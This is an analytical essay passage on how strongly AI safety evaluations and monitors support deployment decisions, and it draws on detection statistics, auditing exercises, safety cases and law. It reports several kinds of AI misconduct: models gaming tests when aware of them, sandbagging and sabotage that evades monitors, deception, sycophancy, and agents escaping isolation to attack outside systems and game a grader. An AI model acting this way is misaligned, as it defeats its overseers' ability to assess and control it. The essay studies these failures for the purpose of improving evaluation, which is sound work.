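| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 14.9% |

Running more tests helps only if they don't all miss the same models. If ten tests each have an independent 30% chance of catching a dangerous model, a clean record on all ten would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.15%. If a dangerous model recognises all ten as tests and behaves well in each, the other nine add nothing and the probability stays at 3.6%, the same as after one test. Evaluation awareness is therefore worse than ordinary noise, which tends to average out over many tests.

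The d in this formula also has to be the detection rate for dangerous models. A dangerous model has more reason than an ordinary one to behave well when it knows it is being tested, so finding that this awareness makes little difference to an ordinary model doesn't show that the same is true of a dangerous one. thezvi makes the same objection to Anthropic's claim that awareness only partly undermines its assessments, arguing that it would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned.

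### Evidence on detection

Researchers can estimate d by deliberately making misaligned models and checking whether an assessment catches them. In one exercise described by Anthropic, an automated auditor working alone identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had given Claude Sonnet 3.5 through its instructions. One of the three it missed was passive underperformance on research, which is easy to confuse with a lack of ability. In another exercise, the auditor rated all four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than the corresponding normal ones. In a third, a person working with an automated auditor caught all three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared two harmless ones.

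These are good results from very small samples. Catching 7 of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%. Even catching 3 of 3 is compatible with a rate as low as 37%, since an assessment with that rate would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

The models were also easier to catch than the ones people worry about. The three saboteurs had no training in concealment. Researchers worked hard to make the trait difficult to find only in the earliest exercise, which used the small Claude Haiku 3.5, and human investigators still found it. Anthropic says its methods have improved since, but as of February it had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest methods and most capable models. In the Mythos 5 incidents, by contrast, a real assessment failed to warn of a real problem. That problem was recklessness in particular circumstances, not a secret plan, so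 the incidents are only indirect evidence about how well assessments detect secret plans.

If one sound model in ten also failed, a pass would mean almost the same as before, but the developer would get 95 false alarms for every 50 dangerous models it tested. It would probably get used to explaining warnings away. A quick manual review found alarming deception in all four altered Sonnet 4 models, but also concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in the four normal ones.

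### Low priors and other replies

Anthropic's main reply is that p was low to begin with. Opus 4.6 closely resembled Opus 4.5, which many people had used for serious work without anyone seeing signs of a consistent dangerous goal. Anthropic also argued that its training gave models little reason to seek power. It had Opus 4.5 rate each training environment for such incentives on a scale from 0 to 100, and none of those it managed to rate scored above 18. When researchers tried to create misaligned models, they mostly got ones that misbehaved inconsistently or readily confessed.

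This argument is reasonable, and Anthropic explicitly limits it to a model similar to an earlier one with a good record. But the conclusion depends mostly on the prior rather than the assessment. Someone who starts at 1% and finds nothing in an assessment with 30% detection ends at 0.7%, and would have been nearly as confident without testing anything. The findings of Højmark and colleagues also give reason for caution about training incentives, because reward-seeking grew during a run in which nobody was trying to produce it. Reward-seeking differs from a secret plan to gain power, but its growth in that run shows that checking environments for obvious bad incentives may not be enough.

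The prior can also change. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage very low. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low rather than very low, citing the recent incidents.

A different reply is that models aren't capable enough to keep up a deception. To pass by pretending, a model would have to keep pretending across many tests and monitored conversations, and Opus 4.6 still got dates wrong and deleted files by accident. When researchers told it to carry out a secret side task while they monitored its reasoning, it succeeded only 18% of the time. This was a good reason to expect a high d for Opus 4.6, but it is a weaker one for later models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal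 monitors. In the same card, OpenAI reports that without such instructions the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules.

Anthropic also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests. Kumari gives the example of monitoring models after release. A dangerous model that behaves well in every test still has to do something harmful eventually, and a monitor may notice when it does. thezvi objects that Anthropic missed three break-ins among some 141,000 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

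Anthropic has since checked which of its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the claim as true. Claude Fable 5's cyberattack filters would have blocked all three incidents.

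## From evidence to the decision to deploy

Even a good assessment leaves some chance that a model is dangerous, and someone has to decide whether that chance is small enough. A developer might reasonably accept a 0.5% chance that a new model will be rude to customers, but not a 0.5% chance that it will help someone start an epidemic. The acceptable chance depends on what would happen if the model were not released and on how bad each possible mistake would be.

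Suppose the homework assistant would have 500 conversations about self-harm a year and fail in 2% of them, or 10. If the school district rejects it, pupils might take 300 of those conversations to a general chatbot that fails 5% of the time, or in 15 of them. On those figures alone, the district should buy the assistant, even though it will handle some conversations badly. The answer could change if an assistant on every school laptop attracts conversations that pupils would otherwise have had with a friend. The district could also allow the assistant only in class, try it in one school for a term, or wait for the next version.

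### Pricing the two mistakes

A developer can release a dangerous model or needlessly delay a safe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns the relative cost of these mistakes into a threshold. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only if

O × Λ ≤ 1/L.

O is the odds, before testing, that the model is dangerous. Λ is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. If L is 100 and O is 1, Λ must be 0.01 or less, so the result must be at least 100 times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is dangerous.

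In Kaur's main examples, a dangerous model is defined by some failure rate and an acceptable one by half that rate. The developer needs 915 independent prompts without a failure if the dangerous rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

Kaur describes the boundary between what a test can and can't support as a calculation rather than a matter of judgement. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on judgements, including the developer's starting odds. A developer that starts with odds of 1 to 20 needs only about 320 clean prompts at the 1% rate. One that starts with odds of 1 to 200 needs no tests, because its odds are already below 1 in 100. Somebody also has to choose L and decide that half the dangerous rate is acceptable. If the developer publishes these choices, outsiders can at least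 see how much of its confidence came from testing.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In a classic 1953 argument, Richard Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Most people would want much stronger evidence for the first.

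If that is right, an evaluator who calls a model "safe for teenagers" has judged how bad a mistake would be.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. He pointed out that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions. A doctor treating a child and a vet treating a monkey may both want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus, but they can tolerate different risks, so no single verdict suits both. Model evaluators face the same problem because one model may be used in a homework assistant, a tax program and a video game.

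On Jeffrey's view, evaluators should publish failure counts with their uncertainty, and each buyer should set its own pass mark. Developers have seldom published enough for this. Kaur found only one harm result in nine of their reports from 2023 to 2025 that gave the exact number of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can leave out what a buyer needs. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five replies to each prompt, so a buyer can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful reply.

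Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements enter much earlier, before there is any probability to report. One of her examples was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists examined the same liver slides but counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. Counting all doubtful growths as cancer leads to more false alarms, and ignoring them leads to more missed cancers. Graders of AI replies face the same choice. If they find 10 clearly harmful replies in 1,000 and another 40 that are borderline, the failure rate is 1% or 5% depending on how they treat the 40.

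Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth keeping, because evaluators have no special authority to decide how much risk parents should accept. But Douglas's argument implies that an evaluator who reports a single rate has already made part of that decision. Evaluators can largely address this by publishing both rates and some of the borderline replies, so that parents can see what is in dispute.

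Companies tend to mix the two jobs. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. Recommending which safeguards are sufficient already involves judging how much risk is tolerable, so the group does more than Jeffrey would have it do. The arrangement still separates the people who weigh the evidence from those who make the final decision, so the company can record when leadership overrules its advisers.

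### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good test results or its testers' doubts. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them. OpenAI later wrote that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

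In a review published that May, OpenAI said its offline evaluations had looked good and users in A/B tests had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

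The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because people often enjoy being agreed with, so a model could do well in them by flattering users. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought might have weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Testers must sometimes feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so the episode doesn't show that developers should always follow testers' instincts. But a short delay would have done little harm. If releasing a bad update is 20 times as bad as holding back a good one for a week, the developer should wait whenever the chance that the update is bad exceeds about 5%. Unease among several experts could easily raise the developer's estimate above that threshold. OpenAI said afterwards that it would block launches based on qualitative evidence even when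 the A/B tests looked good.

### Why failing usually says more than passing

One correct explanation disproves a developer's claim that its model can't explain how to make a nerve agent, but a thousand failed attempts don't prove the claim, because someone else may ask more skilfully. In Kaur's terms, if a procedure wrongly reports such a capability 1% of the time, and always finds one again once it has found it, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. A test that finds nothing hardly changes those odds when successes are rare.

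The comparison is more complicated when the question is how often a model fails. The table uses Kaur's formulas for a benchmark of 520 independent prompts, again with half the dangerous failure rate as the acceptable rate. It shows how much each result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous.

| Dangerous failure rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
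| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |

When failures are rare, a clean result is almost no evidence of safety, while a single failure almost doubles the odds of danger. Kaur points out that a clean result becomes stronger evidence than a single failure once the dangerous rate is above about 0.13%.

That conclusion is misleading for common failures. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate should fail two or three times. A single failure is therefore also evidence that the model is acceptable, as Kaur acknowledges in the technical discussion. The dangerous rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to count against the model and a clean result to be stronger evidence than that failure. Serious harms are usually much rarer than that, and for them a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

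Both calculations assume that the prompts resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

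A better test can make a pass more informative. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. Withstanding one such campaign cuts a model's odds of being dangerous to a ninth. If the dangerous rate is 0.1%, a developer would need about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to learn as much. But if the red-teamers also break 85% of acceptable models, withstanding five of their campaigns is weaker evidence than withstanding one that breaks only 10% of them. Kaur invented these rates as illustrations. Red-teamers could measure the real rates on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. They would have to count campaigns rather than prompts, because an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

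A failed test can stop a release, as it did in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission.

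Even this decision involved a trade-off. Jain said that keeping a model within scope can conflict with getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. The results showed that it had improved in one respect and got worse in two others, so OpenAI had to weigh them, and it decided that the greater persistence didn't justify the deception.

### "The model can't do this, so it is safe"

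For several years, developers avoided many of these judgements by arguing that their models weren't capable of serious harm. Researchers call this an inability argument. For biological weapons, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To add to the danger, a model would have to give someone substantial help with a step that they couldn't otherwise manage.
2. A model that could give such help would score well on certain tests.
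3. The testers got the model to perform as well as it can.
4. The model scored badly.
5. Nobody will make it much more capable after release, for instance by training it further or giving it better tools.
6. The model therefore doesn't add much to the danger of biological weapons.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's motives or on safeguards that attackers might remove. A model without knowledge of biology can't provide it, however cleverly someone asks. But the conclusion covers only the harm the tests were about. For example, the GPT-4o update encouraged people's anger, which required no dangerous knowledge.

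Critics complained in 2025 that companies published test results without explaining why those results showed that a model was safe. In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI nevertheless placed the model below its threshold for dangerous capability, without explaining how it reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it. Google DeepMind gave scores on six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human scores to compare them with. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

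These omissions concern the second premise, which links a score to an ability to help. A company may have good reason to keep its test questions about weapons secret, but it could still publish the score at which it would have stopped the release.

The third premise was also doubtful. Google DeepMind at first gave one model a single attempt at each task in a test of AI research skills and reported a score of about 0.15. The score rose to about 0.72 when it was recalculated to allow several attempts. Real users can also try again, so the higher figure was probably the better guide to what they could achieve.

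The fourth premise fails as models improve. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described this in early 2025. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year.

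The prediction was broadly right, though slightly early for some risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the highest cyber capability level in its framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. Capability has also become harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found this for skills used in AI research.

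If a model scores high, the developer loses its argument that the model is safe, and it needs a different one. The score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, though. Novices in the laboratory trial got little measurable help from models that did very well on written tests.

Once a model is capable of causing harm, developers usually argue instead that safeguards will stop it. They then have to test those safeguards. In a control evaluation, testers assume that the model is trying to get past its safeguards and look for strategies it could use. Shlegeris compares this to a bank that expects some of its tellers to be dishonest and makes it difficult for any of them to steal. This argument is harder to maintain than the argument that a model is incapable of harm, because it depends on every safeguard continuing to work.

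### Harm before release

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed that a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company was measuring its models' hacking ability to decide which safeguards they would need after release, and had reduced the existing safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents got out of their isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems, obtained some private data, and later took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

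Much of the trouble came from the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents had little chance of solving these tasks honestly, but they kept going. Most had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answers, so they went on attacking outside systems for days without improving their scores.

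METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the grader worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

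METR's report is valuable because it doesn't rely only on OpenAI's conclusions, but its independence had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR stated that every important redaction was explained. METR also wrote that it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but that it stood by its findings.

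OpenAI had evidence of the problem before the attack, but it didn't reach the people deciding whether it was safe to continue. In late May, one of the company's teams noticed agents using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the agents' behaviour was, and they allowed the cyber tests to resume.

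Running a dangerous test therefore needs its own justification. A developer has to choose how to contain the model before seeing the results, so it has to assume that the model may be more capable than expected. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Those safeguards would have been more useful during the test than on the finished product.

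OpenAI's rules now cover the period before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and use by outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and reviewers consider the safeguards as well as the model. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model is well behaved. It trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gets wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own good behaviour and on the controls built into the product.

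OpenAI's wording leaves some discretion about who decides. The company writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements and that a board committee may oversee them. A rule requiring this review above a stated level of capability would be harder to set aside when a release is urgent.

### Safety cases

The November rules also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other industries use them for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls safety cases an aspiration and says they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

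A short safety case for the homework assistant might start from the claim that giving it to the district's 13-year-olds for one school year will lead to less serious harm than leaving them to use other chatbots. The district and its supplier would then set out the argument with invented evidence such as this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant seldom responds dangerously to a pupil at risk | No serious failures in 1,000 test conversations with the finished product, graded by counsellors | The same contractor wrote all the conversations |
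| Counsellors will soon learn of serious failures | The monitor flagged 47 of 50 conversations that staff had planted | Real failures may be less obvious |
| Without the assistant, pupils would use something worse | 240 of 400 pupils in a survey already ask a general chatbot about personal problems | Some of them may stop once the novelty wears off |
| The first three steps will remain true | The supplier must repeat the tests before each update, and the district can switch the assistant off within an hour | An update may introduce a failure that the tests don't cover |

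Setting out the argument this way shows which conclusion depends on which evidence. If the monitor had flagged only 20 of the 50 planted conversations, the second step would fail, however good the refusal rate was. The district could then look for another way to support that step or drop the claim. The doubts can also lead to conditions on deployment, such as hiring a second contractor to write more conversations or limiting the assistant to hours when a counsellor is on duty.

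Apollo Research is assessing a similar set of claims about OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the four claims: training did not reward models for subverting their developers, strong tests don't elicit subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the two before it, because a record with no known attempts is much less reassuring if a model can subvert its developers without leaving visible signs.

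Kaur suggests a more formal check. Each piece of evidence can change the odds only so much, so a safety case would be unsound if its stated confidence exceeded what all its evidence could provide. This would catch an argument that bases a one-in-a-million claim on 1,000 clean conversations. But Kaur hasn't worked out how to combine different kinds of evidence and doubts whether the idea would work on real safety cases.

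A more serious objection is that people can write a safety case to fit a decision they have already made. Someone whose job is to argue that a product is safe will look for supporting evidence and may stop looking once there is enough to fill the document. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

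AI developers are under similar pressure, and they also write most of the tests. The Nimrod shows that a safety case can be worse than useless if it makes people stop worrying. But a list of scores can also make people stop worrying, and it is harder to criticise because nobody has written down how the scores are supposed to support the decision.

It would help if developers recorded the harms they will test for and the criteria for a decision before they see the results, as Kaur wants. They could also pay a separate team to argue that the release is unsafe. Outside assessors can do some of this work if they are free to publish bad news. Apollo is allowed to report unfavourable findings about OpenAI, which can ask for redactions only to protect confidential information. However, Apollo can't publish what it learned only from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.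 thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations but doesn't treat a good score as sufficient. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods and must conduct and document adversarial tests. Whatever the results, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A high score on a capability test can even help bring a model under these duties.

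The Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that mark exams. These systems must pass their developers' tests against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and the developers must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept and leave a safety margin.

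OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets European and Californian rules. The framework applies to models the company has released and, when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight, to models used only inside the company. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was one of these internal models.

Encarnación and colleagues note that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued draft guidelines for automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. The guidelines are voluntary and cover how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. They could make scores more reliable and easier to compare, but they don't set a score at which a model counts as safe to release.

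State laws deal more directly with the decision. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains that laws in California and New York require large developers to review whether their safeguards are adequate when they decide to release a model or use it extensively internally. Neither law sets a minimum standard for those safeguards. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company has followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is adequate.
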